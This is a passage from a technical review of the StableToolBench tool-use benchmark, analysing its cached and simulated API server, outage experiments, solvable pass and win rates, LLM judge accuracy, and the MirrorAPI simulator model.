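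Scores fell considerably as the share of disabled tools rose. Guo and colleagues show this in a graph without printing the values, so readers can only estimate the size of each drop.

The direction of the result is unsurprising, because every request in this group relies on a single tool, and disabling that tool removes all of its APIs. An agent that needs a forecast from a disabled weather tool has no other source for it. On requests that combine several tools, performance might drop less if one tool can replace another, such as a second museum directory, or more if any one failure leaves the answer incomplete.

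Guo and colleagues also scored this experiment with StableToolBench's stricter rules, because they no longer trusted ToolEval's. They counted only tasks they had already judged solvable, and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. An agent that reported a broken tool therefore could not pass on the grounds that its task was unsolvable. The experiment shows that outages lower the stricter score. Under ToolEval's rules, such an agent could pass, so the same outages might have lowered the pass rate by less, or even raised it.

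## StableToolBench's virtual API server

Outages lower scores when nothing replaces the missing services. Guo and colleagues therefore put a program, which they call a virtual API server, between the agent and RapidAPI's services. The agent makes the same calls as before and receives a stored, live or simulated response.

### One call through the server

Suppose the agent in the Lyon example searches the first museum directory for museums open on Saturday 9 March 2024. Its call contains a category (travel), a tool (the directory), an API (the search function) and the arguments (Lyon and the date). The server handles the call as follows.

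1. It looks in the cache for an entry with the same category, tool, API name and arguments. If it finds one, it returns the stored response.
2. If it finds none, it tries the live API and returns the response if the call succeeds.
3. If the live call fails, it asks GPT-4 Turbo to write a response. The prompt contains the API's documentation, the new call, and up to five cached calls with their responses as examples.
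4. It saves the live or simulated response in the cache.

Once the server has simulated a response to a call, it returns the same response whenever that call is repeated. If GPT-4 Turbo invents a silk museum, every later agent that runs the same search will find it. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but it also makes mistakes permanent. If the invented list wrongly includes a museum in Paris, every later agent that runs the search will get that error too.

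In the software that Guo and colleagues released, saving new API responses is optional, and saved responses go into a separate folder from the cache that users download. Two research groups that start from the same download can therefore get different responses to the same call, such as a search for museums in Lyon, unless they exchange their new entries.

Guo and colleagues describe the examples in the simulator's prompt as real API calls, but the cache also contains simulated responses. If the server picks examples from the whole cache, GPT-4 Turbo will sometimes imitate responses it generated earlier.

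The live step is meant to keep the system realistic, but it preserves some of the old instability. An uncached call gets a real response if the service is up and a simulated one if it is down, so the response can depend on when the call is made. Live calls also go through ToolBench's own server, which requires a key, so if that server failed, every uncached call would go to the simulator.

Dates cause two problems for any cache. The wording of a request about "tomorrow" stays the same, but an agent that knows the date will put a new one in its API call each day, so the call won't match the one stored the day before. If a forecast API takes only a city, the same call will always match and return the forecast from the day it was first made. One solution path could therefore combine an old cached forecast, a list of museums from a live API and simulated opening hours.

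### A simulator that never reports an error

Guo and colleagues instruct GPT-4 Turbo to act as an API server and return a record with two fields, "error" and "response". The error field "should remain empty". The response should have practical content and be about 100 to 200 words long. If the cached examples are mostly error messages, GPT-4 Turbo should use its own judgment to write something relevant.

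These instructions make sense for replacing dead services, because many recorded calls had failed and a simulator that copied them would be just as useless. But the instructions also remove error messages for mistakes the agent made. If the agent leaves out the city or writes the date in the wrong format, a real directory might reject the call, and a competent agent would read the message and correct its mistake. The simulator has to produce museums anyway, so a careless agent can get as good a response as a careful one, and the call doesn't test whether the agent can recover.

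In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise StableToolBench for answering invalid calls. Their own simulator checks each call before responding. It uses fixed rules to check the tool's name, required arguments and data types, and a language model to detect values that make no sense, such as a company name where the tool needs a stock ticker. On one set of test calls, these checks caught every syntactic error and 63% to 71% of semantic errors, depending on the model.

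*SynthTools* (2025) requires error messages for incorrect or incomplete calls, and the simulator prompt in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (2026) begins with a check that the call is valid. The empty error field in StableToolBench is therefore a design decision, which anyone reusing the server to study errors would have to reverse. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models respond to failed tool calls, uses the same sequence of cache, live call and simulator, with GPT-4o as the simulator. The benchmark would not serve its purpose if GPT-4o answered every faulty call with useful content.

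Guo and colleagues kept some failed calls in StableToolBench's cache for realism, but their filter discards records that contain certain keywords, including "parameter". It would therefore discard a useful error message such as "missing required parameter: city". If the server also uses these keywords to decide whether a live call succeeded, it will treat a working service's rejection of a bad call as an outage, and GPT-4 Turbo will replace the rejection with a simulated result, such as a list of museums.

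The required length makes simulated responses more uniform than real ones. The sample call in the prompt checks whether a logistics service is running, which a real service could answer in one word. But a real museum directory might return hundreds of entries, and the agent would have to pick out the three that are open. A 200-word response gives the agent much less to search through.

### Related calls, simulated separately

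GPT-4 Turbo's prompt contains the documentation, the examples and the current call, but not the user's request or anything the agent has done so far. When a call depends on the response to an earlier one, the model therefore has to simulate the new response without access to the earlier one.

In Path B, the agent gets a list of museums from the second directory and then looks up their opening hours. Suppose both APIs are down and each call is simulated separately. The simulated directory returns a made-up museum with the ID 4127. The simulated opening-hours API has no record of that museum, so it might return the hours of one with a different name in a different city. The examples in the prompt are unlikely to help, since they show how the opening-hours API responds, not what the directory returned.

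An agent that notices the contradiction can't easily resolve it. If it repeats the call, the cache may return the same response, and if it tries another directory, it gets a third invented response. A judge might well prefer an agent that missed the contradiction, because that agent could finish with a shorter path and a more confident answer.

Zhang and colleagues raise this objection too in *Gecko*, where the simulator receives a running summary of the effects of earlier calls. GPT-4o rehearsed a set of multi-step tasks in the simulator before attempting them with the benchmark's real tools. It completed 72.0% of them when the simulator had the summary and 68.0% when it didn't. The experiment measures the value of rehearsal, so it is only indirect evidence about benchmarks, but it suggests that consistency between calls affects how useful a simulation is. Inconsistency is a worse problem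 for tools that change data.

### Disabling services with the server in place

Guo and colleagues repeated their outage experiment with the virtual server running. They again disabled up to half of the tools that had worked in their survey, but this time sent calls to those tools straight to the simulator. The table gives each agent's solvable pass rate (SoPR), averaged over the six test groups. SoPR counts only tasks the researchers had judged solvable beforehand.

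| Agent | Method | 0% disabled | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | ReAct | 49.1 | 48.7 | 51.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | DFS | 68.1 | 70.9 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | ReAct | 55.4 | 55.5 | 58.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | DFS | 69.7 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 69.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | ReAct | 52.1 | 52.4 | 53.9 | 50.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | DFS | 69.9 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 71.6 |
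| GPT-4 Turbo | ReAct | 60.8 | 62.8 | 64.2 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | DFS | 73.2 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.2 |

No agent's score varies by more than 3.7 points, and scores average 0.2 points higher with half the tools disabled than with none disabled. The only change in the ranking is that GPT-4 and the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo with DFS, which were 0.2 points apart to begin with, swap places.

The server keeps the average score steady when services fail, as Guo and colleagues intended. The result also counts against the worry that a simulator with no error messages makes the tasks much easier, since scores would then have risen as more tools moved to the simulator. It doesn't settle the matter, because the experiment compares a partly simulated backend with a more heavily simulated one. Even in the 0% column, many services were already dead and other responses came from the cache. An average can also stay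 level while some tasks become easier and others harder.

How much the test proves also depends on whether calls to disabled tools skipped the cache. If they did, as the description implies, the simulator answered a large share of the calls. If the server checked the cache first, most of these agents' calls would have returned a stored response whether or not the tool was disabled.

Guo and colleagues ran each agent once per condition and graded each run three times. Their reported error margins, between 0.5 and 1.8 points, reflect disagreement between those gradings and exclude variation between repeated runs of the agent.

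The judge was a larger source of instability than the services. In June 2024, Guo and colleagues announced that the version of GPT-4 Turbo they had used for grading might "produce unstable evaluations", and they rescored their February runs with a later version. Average scores fell by amounts ranging from 2.5 points for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo with ReAct to 12.6 points for GPT-4 Turbo with DFS. For every agent in the table, changing the judge affected the score more than disabling half of the tools did. The revised paper still uses the old judge's scores for its stability tests.

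### Changing the simulator

OpenAI could alter GPT-4 Turbo at any time, so Guo and colleagues also checked whether the choice of simulator affected the scores. They tried two releases of GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator, each at temperatures of 1 and 0.1. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. The agent whose score varied most was GPT-4 Turbo with DFS, with a spread of 4.1 points (73.2% to 77.3%). Most of the other agents' scores varied by 1 to 3.5 points.

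Guo and colleagues consider this variation acceptable and conclude that the simulator is robust. But their description of the test doesn't mention turning off the cache. If it was on, many calls would never have reached the simulator, so replacing the simulator could have had little effect. The two releases also came from the same family and used the same prompt. Letting the simulator reject bad calls would be a much larger change than using a different temperature, and this test doesn't show how that would affect the scores.

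### How real the responses look

Stable scores are of little use if the simulated responses are obviously fake, so Guo and colleagues ran what they call a "Turing Test". They took 70 working APIs and paired a real response from each with a simulated response to the same call. Three annotators read a description of the API and judged which response looked more real. They also compared the responses' format and relevance to the call. Ties were common, but when the annotators chose one, they picked the simulated response more often.

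Guo and colleagues take this as a success for the simulator, but annotators who could not tell the two apart would have picked each about equally often. If the preference is more than chance, the simulated responses differed from the real ones in a way people liked, perhaps because real services return sparse or badly formatted data and the simulator never does. An agent that does well on the tidier responses may still do poorly on the real ones. All 70 APIs were also working, whereas the simulator is meant to replace broken ones, for which the cache may hold few useful examples.

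Even occasional bad responses add up over a path. If each simulated response had, say, an independent one-in-ten chance of being unreasonable, a path with four of them would contain at least one bad response with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the simulator gives the same response regardless of the arguments. They called each of 60 APIs five times with different arguments, and only two APIs returned the same response more than once. The simulator evidently takes the arguments into account, but responses that differ can still be wrong. For example, searches for museums in "Lyon" and "Lyon, France" should return the same list, but this test would count two conflicting lists as desirable diversity.

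For a broader comparison, Guo and colleagues sent identical calls to real and simulated versions of 246 APIs, represented the meaning of each response numerically, and plotted the results on a map. The real and simulated responses covered similar areas, but the map may not show whether their details matched. Two forecasts for Lyon would probably appear close together even if one gave 12 degrees and the other 30.

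None of these tests checks whether a response is true, so an invented museum with a believable name and address could pass all of them. Guo and colleagues' argument that a reasonable temperature is good enough is persuasive when the agent looks up one fact and reports it, but less so when the facts determine what the agent should do next. If no museum in Lyon were open on the requested day, a good agent would discover this and suggest another day. The simulator, which has to supply useful content, would probably produce an open museum and make the task easier.

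Zhang and colleagues tested whether their own simulator's responses lead to the right verdict, which is closer to what a benchmark needs. They took GPT-4o's attempts at tasks for which an official program determines success, and had a language model judge each attempt twice, once with responses from the real tools and once with simulated ones. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successful attempts with real responses and 91.3% with simulated ones. It caught 87.5% of the failures either way. Simulation therefore made the judge somewhat less accurate, even though the simulator checks arguments and keeps track of earlier calls. The StableToolBench team itself became more cautious. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report a "significant gap" between the behaviour of simulated APIs and actual responses.

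### How much the cache covers

These problems matter less for a comparison between agents when the cache can answer more calls. Guo and colleagues built the cache from ToolBench's training data, its released test runs and their own experiments. The separate counts for these three sources add up to about 320,000 records before filtering, but the paper gives the total as 352,630. After filtering, 164,980 records remained, 83% of them from the new experiments. The published counts do not separate live responses from simulated ones.

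StableToolBench froze its cache on 13 February 2024, the day after the last update, and ran eight agents to see how many of their calls the cache could answer. It compared the final cache with a midway version and with the starting version, which contained only the ToolBench data.

| Agent | Method | Start: 28,388 entries (%) | Mid-way: 151,152 (%) | Final cache: 164,980 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
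| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | ReAct | 11.7 | 36.2 | 96.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | DFS | 11.6 | 34.5 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | ReAct | 11.7 | 36.2 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | DFS | 11.7 | 35.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | ReAct | 11.8 | 35.1 | 91.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | DFS | 11.4 | 34.5 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | ReAct | 11.6 | 35.0 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | DFS | 11.8 | 34.5 | 77.8 |

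ToolBench had released the runs of the first four agents, and about 97% of their calls hit the final cache. Guo and colleagues regard the other four as new methods and judge their hit rates of 76% to 91% high enough to reduce the instability considerably.

The mid-way column makes that conclusion doubtful. The mid-way cache already had 91.6% of the final entries, yet answered only about 35% of calls. The 122,764 entries added between the start and the mid-way version raised the hit rate by about 23 points. The last 13,828 raised it by another 41 to 63 points, depending on the agent, which is at least fifteen times as much per entry.

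The most likely explanation is that the last batch recorded these same agents working on these same tasks. The server saves responses as it runs, and the frozen-cache runs repeated the main experiments, which had used all eight agents. If the last batch included the main experiments, even the "new" agents were mostly repeating calls from their own earlier runs. The mid-way figures fit this explanation, since the newer agents had almost the same hit rates as the older ones until the final entries were added.

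A high hit rate in this table therefore shows mainly that an agent repeats its calls when it retries a task. This is useful for anyone re-running a published agent, since nearly all of its responses will be the same as before, but it is a poor guide to an agent that nobody has run on the benchmark. For such an agent, an estimate of 35% is probably too low, because the final cache includes other agents' calls on the same tasks, but 76% to 91% may well be too high.

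Small differences in hit rate add up because most solution paths contain several calls. If hits were independent, all the responses in a four-call path would come from the cache 89% of the time at a hit rate of 97%, 33% of the time at 76%, and less than 2% of the time at 35%. Real hits probably cluster in the easier tasks, which would make these differences smaller. Still, a new agent would often get at least one response that depended on the state of a live service or that GPT-4 Turbo had just made up.

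This could bias a comparison between old and new agents. An older agent's calls may return recorded errors that survived the filter, while a new agent that words its search differently misses the cache and gets useful content from the simulator. The new agent would then have an advantage unrelated to its skill. It might instead do worse if separately simulated responses contradict each other more than recorded ones do. Readers can't tell from an average score which has happened.

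The cache's exact-match requirement is part of the difficulty. *Firefly* (2026), which generates tool-use data from real APIs, relaxes it. When a call is not in its cache, a program retrieves the most similar stored calls, and a language model decides whether one of them means the same thing, for example because it differs only in a plural. If one does, the agent gets the stored response unchanged; otherwise it gets an error. Exact copies of real outputs made up 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent. This method avoids inventing results for unfamiliar searches, but it penalises an agent for a sensible call that nobody recorded, which is a serious drawback in a benchmark where a task can have many solution paths.

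Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the cache may not work as well for future methods, and they planned to update it slowly. Researchers have continued to use the server with later agents. *Notation Matters* (2026), which compares data formats for agents, ran 330 of the benchmark's solvable tasks on it. The paper describes a server that sends every call missing from the cache to a GPT-4-based simulator, without trying the live API first. Publishing each agent's cache hit rate next to its score would show readers how much of the result depends on stored responses and how much on the simulator.

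## StableToolBench's solvable pass rate and win rate

Even with stable API responses, scores are unstable if the judge classifies the same task as solvable in one run and unsolvable in another. ToolEval's judge made this decision anew in every run, and an agent could pass just because the judge labeled its task unsolvable. In early 2024, AnyTool and StableToolBench each addressed this by selecting the solvable tasks before any agent ran.

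### Choosing the tasks in advance

*AnyTool* (Du, Wei and Zhang, 2024) describes an agent that searches ToolBench's whole collection for useful APIs instead of starting with an assigned set. ToolEval's rule is especially lenient for such an agent, because a bad search can make a task look impossible. When Du and colleagues picked the APIs at random, GPT-4 called nearly every task unsolvable, and the pass rate was 99.0%.

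Let $N$ be the number of tasks the judge calls unsolvable, $S$ the number it calls solved and $U$ the number it calls unsolved. Du and colleagues give ToolBench's pass rate as the formula on the left and replace it with the one on the right:

$$R_{\text{ToolBench}} = \frac{N + S}{N + S + U} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{AnyTool}} = \frac{S}{S + U}$$

The formula on the right removes the judge's check of whether a task is solvable, so every task counts as either solved or unsolved. An agent with only irrelevant tools would score close to 100% under ToolBench's formula and close to zero under AnyTool's.

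The new formula is only fair if every task can be solved, so Du and colleagues reviewed the tasks by hand and kept 632. They removed requests that lacked essential information, such as a phone number, or contained fake details, such as a nonexistent web address. They also removed requests that named a specific API or were too broad to grade, although an agent might well have completed some of these.

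On these tasks, GPT-4 with DFS and the assigned APIs passed 38.9%, compared with the 71.1% that Qin and colleagues published. The change in formula can't account for the whole difference, because the tasks, the judge and the condition of the live services had also changed.

For StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 vote on whether each of ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks was solvable. Under their prompt, a task is unsolvable if it contains invalid information or needs more information than the user gave, and solvable if the available tools are enough. According to the paper, a task needed "more than two" votes to count as solvable, which would mean all three. But the project's README and web page both describe a majority vote, so two votes were probably enough. The vote left 765 tasks.

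Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) cut the list further in *CodeTool*. They found that some calls failed because the cache had no stored response, even for calls repeated from StableToolBench's own experiments, so they dropped the tasks they could not reproduce and kept 580.

| Group | All tasks | StableToolBench's vote | AnyTool's review | CodeTool's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1-Inst. | 200 | 163 | 115 | 131 |
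| I1-Tool | 200 | 158 | 132 | 118 |
| I1-Cat. | 200 | 153 | 142 | 122 |
| I2-Inst. | 200 | 106 | 107 | 92 |
| I2-Cat. | 200 | 124 | 98 | 100 |
| I3-Inst. | 100 | 61 | 38 | 17 |
| Total | 1,100 | 765 | 632 | 580 |

The vote kept 79% of the single-tool tasks but only 58% of those that combine several tools, so StableToolBench tests such combinations less than ToolBench did. The totals for StableToolBench and AnyTool measure different things, because AnyTool assessed whether any APIs in the whole collection could resolve a request, while StableToolBench's prompt refers to the tools currently available.

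The three models voted without calling any tools, so they could not check the details that ChatGPT had made up for ToolBench's requests. A malformed email address is easy to spot, but a made-up product number looks much like a real one. The models would probably label a task with such a number solvable, and StableToolBench's simulator might then generate a fictional product to match it.

Guo and colleagues compared the three models' votes on whether tasks were solvable with human labels for a sample of 100 tasks, and the models were right between 71% and 82% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 87% of the time and would still misclassify roughly 140 of the 1,100 tasks. The actual number could be higher, since language models tend to make mistakes on the same tasks. But the mistakes are now the same for every agent, which removes the largest distortion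 in the 2024 re-run of ToolBench.

### How the two scores are calculated

The solvable pass rate (SoPR) is the pass rate on solvable tasks only. The judge labels each answer "Solved", "Unsolved" or "Unsure", and Guo and colleagues write that these labels score 1, 0.5 and 0 points "respectively". Read literally, this gives an "Unsolved" answer half a point and an "Unsure" answer none.

The order is almost certainly a slip. Under the literal reading, an agent could score below 50% only if the judge was unsure about many of its answers. ToolLLaMA with ReAct scored 25.2% on one group before its code was corrected, so the judge would have had to be unsure about at least half of its answers. In the repeated ToolBench runs, an earlier judge was unsure about 5% to 11%. The sensible reading is one point for a solved answer, half a point for an unsure one and nothing for an unsolved one. If $Q$ is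 the number of unsure answers, then

$$\text{SoPR} = 100 \times \frac{S + \frac{1}{2}Q}{S + U + Q}$$

The README gives the commands for computing SoPR but not the point values, so it does not settle the question. The project page has the same wording as the paper, and Lu and colleagues repeat the order in their description of the metric.

The judge grades every path three times, and Guo and colleagues average the results. Their overall score is the mean of the six groups' scores, regardless of group size, so one I3 task moves it by 0.27 points, while one I1-Inst. task moves it by 0.10.

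The solvable win rate (SoWR) compares an agent with the baseline, GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) using ReAct, on the same tasks. If one path is solved and the other unsolved, the solved path wins automatically. In all other cases, GPT-4 Turbo compares the two paths three times, and Guo and colleagues take the most frequent verdict. One of two failed paths can therefore win, even though both score zero on SoPR.

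Guo and colleagues describe the comparison as a "win-lose decision" and do not mention ties. Their published results from May 2024 fit that description, since every group's SoWR corresponds to a whole number of wins, with no sign of the half-wins that ToolEval gave for ties.

*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) counts each tie as half a win when it reports SoWR. In the I2-Cat. group, LLaMA-3.1-8B had 32 wins, 62 losses and 30 ties, for a SoWR of 37.9%. It would have been 25.8% if ties had counted as zero wins. Either figure could be reported as SoWR, so two SoWRs are hard to compare unless the tie rule for each is known.

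### Two rankings of the same agents

The table gives the percentage scores of the February 2024 runs under both judges. The first judge was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. The second, which Guo and colleagues used in May, was the version OpenAI released in April.

| Agent | Method | SoPR, preview judge | SoPR, April judge | SoWR, preview judge | SoWR, April judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | ReAct | 49.1 | 46.6 | – | – |
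| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | DFS | 68.1 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | ReAct | 55.4 | 48.2 | 54.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | DFS | 69.7 | 58.5 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | ReAct | 52.1 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | DFS | 69.9 | 62.2 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | ReAct | 60.8 | 53.1 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | DFS | 73.2 | 60.6 | 72.9 | 70.2 |

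With the April judge, which agent is better depends on the measure. GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct has a SoPR of 53.1% and a SoWR of 71.3%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo with DFS solves more tasks, at 63.0%, but wins fewer comparisons, at 64.7%. The ranking also reverses when both models use DFS, so the different search methods don't explain it.

ToolLLaMA is a more extreme example. After Guo and colleagues corrected its code, ToolLLaMA with DFS had a SoPR of 54.6%, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct. The README lists its average SoWR as 54.0%, but the six group scores beside it average 46.1%. If the group scores are right, the two agents' win rates differ by 25 points despite nearly equal SoPRs, and ToolLLaMA loses to a baseline that solves fewer tasks.

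The formula that separated automatic wins from judged ones in the ToolBench re-run can also approximately explain these gaps. It isn't exact here because unsure answers receive half-points. If the judge had split its direct comparisons evenly, GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct would have had a win rate of about 53%, because of its small lead in SoPR. The judge's comparisons added the other 18 points, but they added only 6.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo with DFS.

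The strength of the preference this implies depends on how many pairs reached the judge. About half would have reached it if GPT-4 Turbo and the baseline succeeded on tasks independently, and more than nine in ten if their successes overlapped as much as their scores allow. Across these two cases, GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct would have won between 69% and 86% of the direct comparisons. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 Turbo with DFS gives 58% to 63%.

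One possible reason GPT-4 Turbo had a high win rate but an ordinary pass rate is that it wrote better answers. SoPR gives one point to any answer that resolves the request, however good it is, while a direct comparison can favour the better of two successful answers or the more useful of two failed attempts. But the judge was also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and language models can favour text that resembles their own, which would produce the same pattern. Guo and colleagues did not have a judge from another company compare the same pairs, so we can't distinguish between the two explanations from the published scores.

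A SoPR is also hard to compare with pass rates from other versions of the benchmark. *EcoAct* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used AnyTool's filtered tasks and scoring script, with APIs that AnyTool had selected. GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct passed 16.0% of those tasks, less than a third of its score on StableToolBench.

### Changing the judge

The April judge's lower scores also changed the SoPR ranking. GPT-4 Turbo with DFS fell from 73.2% to 60.6%, which moved it from first place to third. GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) with DFS fell only from 68.1% to 63.0% and rose from fourth to first. The new top three are within 2.4 points of one another, so their exact order means little, but GPT-4 Turbo no longer has a clear lead.

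Only the judge seems to have changed for these eight agents. The README lists the new scores together with a move to a newer version of OpenAI's API, which could affect new runs but shouldn't alter old ones. The table omits ToolLLaMA because its scores in the current README come from corrected code, so differences from the paper's scores would reflect changes in both the agent and the judge.

SoWR changed by 2.9 points on average, compared with 7.2 for SoPR, and GPT-4 Turbo kept the top two places. This would be expected from a stricter judge, since a higher standard lowers all the pass rates but can leave the result of comparing two answers unchanged. Some SoWR scores changed more, including that of GPT-4 (June 2023) with ReAct, which rose by 7.5 points.

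The change of judge also provides a weak test for self-preference. The GPT-4 Turbo agent and the preview judge had the same model name, so if that judge favoured its own answers, GPT-4 Turbo's scores should have fallen most when the April version replaced it. GPT-4 Turbo with DFS had the largest fall in SoPR, 12.6 points, but ToolLLaMA with DFS fell by almost as much, 12.1 points on its uncorrected runs. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate rose slightly with ReAct and fell slightly with DFS. These results show no clear sign of self-preference, though the test would miss any preference that the two judges share.

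Changing the judge lowered DFS's scores more than ReAct's for every model, including ToolLLaMA. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's gain from DFS shrank from 12.4 points to 7.5. So the choice of judge affects conclusions about search methods as well as models. Guo and colleagues don't explain the pattern.

Lu and colleagues offer a plausible reason why judges disagree. When they tested StableToolBench's grading script, they found that models differed over how fully an answer had to resolve the request, which made the scores unstable. Models might disagree about a partial answer like path B in the Lyon example. Lu and colleagues wrote clearer criteria for the three labels, which should make scores more consistent but also makes their SoPR slightly different from the original measure.

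In their 2025 work on simulated APIs, Guo and colleagues changed the judge again, using GPT-4o for SoPR. They also added a score called Final Answer Completeness, which is based only on the request and the final answer.

### Checking the judges against people

The human check in which GPT-3.5 did poorly also covered the models that Guo and colleagues chose for StableToolBench. The table gives the share of decisions each model got right.

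| Model | Is the task solvable? (100 tasks) | Is it solved? (50 answers) | Which path is better? (50 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini Pro | 82% | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 71% | – | – |

GPT-4 Turbo looks like a much better judge of pairs than GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was right on 39 of the 50, compared with 28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. But the sample is small, so GPT-4 Turbo's true accuracy could plausibly be between about 66% and 90%.

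GPT-4 scored 37 out of 50 when judging whether an answer solved the task, and GPT-3.5 scored 34. Guo and colleagues write that GPT-4 "significantly outperforms" GPT-3.5 on both kinds of decision, but a three-answer gap is weak evidence of any difference. SoPR therefore gained more from the fixed list of tasks than from any demonstrated improvement in grading answers.

The check on AnyTool was more encouraging. Du and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators on 96.5% of pass verdicts for AnyTool's answers to the I1-Inst. tasks, while GPT-3.5 agreed on only 73.9%. AnyTool tries again whenever GPT-4 rejects its answer, so it has several chances to get a mistaken pass. But if the check covered all 115 tasks in the group, GPT-4 and the evaluators disagreed on only four.

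It is hard to say why GPT-4 did so well there while GPT-4 Turbo did only moderately well on StableToolBench. The models, agents and tasks all differed, and StableToolBench's judge has a third label, which gives it another way to make mistakes. The 96.5% comes from one agent on single-tool tasks, so I would not assume it holds for the rest of the benchmark.

All accuracy figures for StableToolBench also come from the original paper, which used the preview judge. Guo and colleagues did not publish a matching human check of the April version of the judge. Lower scores could therefore come from a more accurate judge or merely a harsher one.

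### What random errors do to a win rate

An inaccurate judge pulls win rates towards 50%, even if it has no bias. Suppose an agent has the better path in a share $w$ of the pairs, and the judge identifies the better path with probability $a$. The agent gets a win when its path is better and the judge is right, or when its path is worse and the judge is wrong. Its observed win rate is therefore

$$w_{\text{obs}} = wa + (1 - w)(1 - a)$$

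If the agent really has the better path 70% of the time, a judge with GPT-4 Turbo's measured accuracy of 78% gives it

$$0.70 \times 0.78 + 0.30 \times 0.22 \approx 0.61$$

A judge with GPT-3.5's accuracy of 56% would give the same agent a win rate of about 52%, which is hard to distinguish from a tie. This may partly explain why DFS barely beat ReAct in the 2024 re-run of ToolBench, where GPT-3.5 was the judge.

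The formula can be rearranged to show how much of an agent's lead survives:

$$w_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A judge that is right 78% of the time preserves 56% of the true lead, and one that is right 56% of the time preserves only 12%. A researcher could recover the true lead by dividing the observed lead by $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the judge's accuracy, but the accuracy is too uncertain. An observed win rate of 61% would imply a true rate of about 84% if the judge's accuracy were 66%, 70% if it were 78%, and 64% if it were 90%.

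This calculation applies only to pairs that the judge decides. It doesn't apply to the whole SoWR of 71.3% for GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct, because some of those wins were automatic.

Automatic wins can also be wrong, because each depends on two pass labels. If each label is right 74% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right for about 55% of pairs. A single wrong label does not always produce the wrong winner, but it can give an agent an automatic win in a pair the judge should have decided, or send the judge a pair the rule should have settled.

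The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever agent has the better path. Suppose instead that it is right 90% of the time when GPT-4 Turbo's path is better and 66% of the time when the baseline's is. If the two agents are evenly matched, the judge's overall accuracy is still 78%, yet GPT-4 Turbo's observed win rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.34 = 0.62$$

A judge with the same measured accuracy can therefore shrink a real lead or create a false one. Guo and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for the 50 pairs. Splitting it by which agent the annotators preferred would help distinguish these cases, though 50 pairs are too few to do so with much confidence.

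## MirrorAPI: a model trained to imitate real APIs

Even with a better judge, a benchmark is unreliable if its tools return unrealistic responses. In StableToolBench's first virtual server, GPT-4 Turbo generated missing responses using an API's documentation and a few cached examples. But documentation leaves out much of what a service does. A museum directory's documentation might list a "city" parameter without mentioning that a misspelt name returns an empty list. In 2025, Guo and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with MirrorAPI, a seven-billion-parameter model they trained on recordings of real API calls.

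MirrorAPI also makes the backend easier to keep fixed, because researchers can download it and keep using the same copy, whereas OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4 Turbo. Guo and colleagues' setup instructions list no setting for a cache or a live service, so every call appears to go to the model. The default temperature is 0, so a repeated call should get nearly the same response. Calls from new and old agents are therefore handled the same way, which the cache could not guarantee.

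### Recording 7,500 APIs

Guo and colleagues started with a new copy of RapidAPI's tools and documentation, which they collected in April 2024, according to its Hugging Face page. They dropped APIs that did not answer a test call. For each remaining API, a language model invented realistic scenarios and wrote requests to fit them, because requests written straight from the documentation tended to be simple and repetitive. They made 200 calls to each API and tried each failed call up to three times.

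They then removed most of the unsuccessful calls but kept about 10,000 that had failed because of bad parameters, such as a missing city. These examples teach MirrorAPI to reject faulty calls, which GPT-4 Turbo could not do under its instructions. But because the filter removed connection failures, MirrorAPI never learned to imitate outages.

A second filter is harder to defend. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each response against the API's documentation, and discarded the pairs that did not match. Much of the documentation was poor, and they worried that mismatches would harm training. But the filter must also have removed some of the undocumented behaviour that they had recorded real calls to capture.

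Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional pairs, working from ten real examples at a time, to enlarge the collection and add data for APIs with few recordings. The final collection had 95,872 pairs from about 7,500 APIs, or roughly 13 per API. The paper does not report how many of these are synthetic.

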